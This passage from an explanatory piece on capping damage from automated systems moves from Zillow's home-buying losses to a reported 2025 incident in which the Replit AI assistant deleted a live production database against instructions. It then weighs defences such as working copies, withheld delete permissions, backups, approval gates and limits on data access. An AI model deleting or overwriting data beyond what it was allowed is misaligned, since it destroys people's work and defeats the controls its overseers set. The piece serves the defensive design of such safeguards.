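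Even after that, Zillow expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the fourth quarter, mainly on homes it had not yet bought but had presumably agreed to buy. A useful cap therefore has to count homes under contract as well as homes the company owns.

### Replit's deleted database

Zillow's loss built up over thousands of purchases, but an agent with access to a company's computers can do serious damage with one command. In 2025, the Replit assistant deleted a *production database*, the live data on which a product depends, despite instructions that forbade it. An instruction to a language model is only more text for it to process, and the model may fail to follow it. The assistant was able to delete the database because its access allowed it to.

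The most direct limit would have been to give the assistant only a copy of the database and have a person transfer its finished changes to the live one. The assistant could then have destroyed only the copy. This arrangement slows the work, because somebody has to maintain the copy and check the changes. It also prevents the assistant from repairing a fault in the live product while everybody is asleep.

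If the assistant needs to work on live data, the company can withhold permission to delete. The assistant could still do similar damage by overwriting every record with zeros, which looks like an ordinary update. Backups protect against both. If the company copies the database every hour to a place the assistant can't reach, it can lose at most about an hour of data, though restoring the rest takes time. A shop that takes 200 orders an hour could lose up to about 200 orders. More frequent copies would reduce the loss but cost more to store.

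Requiring a person to approve every action an agent takes uses up that person's attention. If the agent asks 100 times a day and each request takes 30 seconds to read properly, the person spends 50 minutes a day on approvals and will be tempted to approve requests without reading them. Approval is more useful if the company reserves it for actions that can't be undone, and if people, rather than the agent, decide in advance which actions those are.

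Backups also can't undo a disclosure. If an agent sends patients' records to the wrong address, the hospital still has its data, but a stranger now has a copy. The only way to cap that harm is to restrict which records the agent can read or where it can send them, but an agent that can read fewer records can help with fewer patients.
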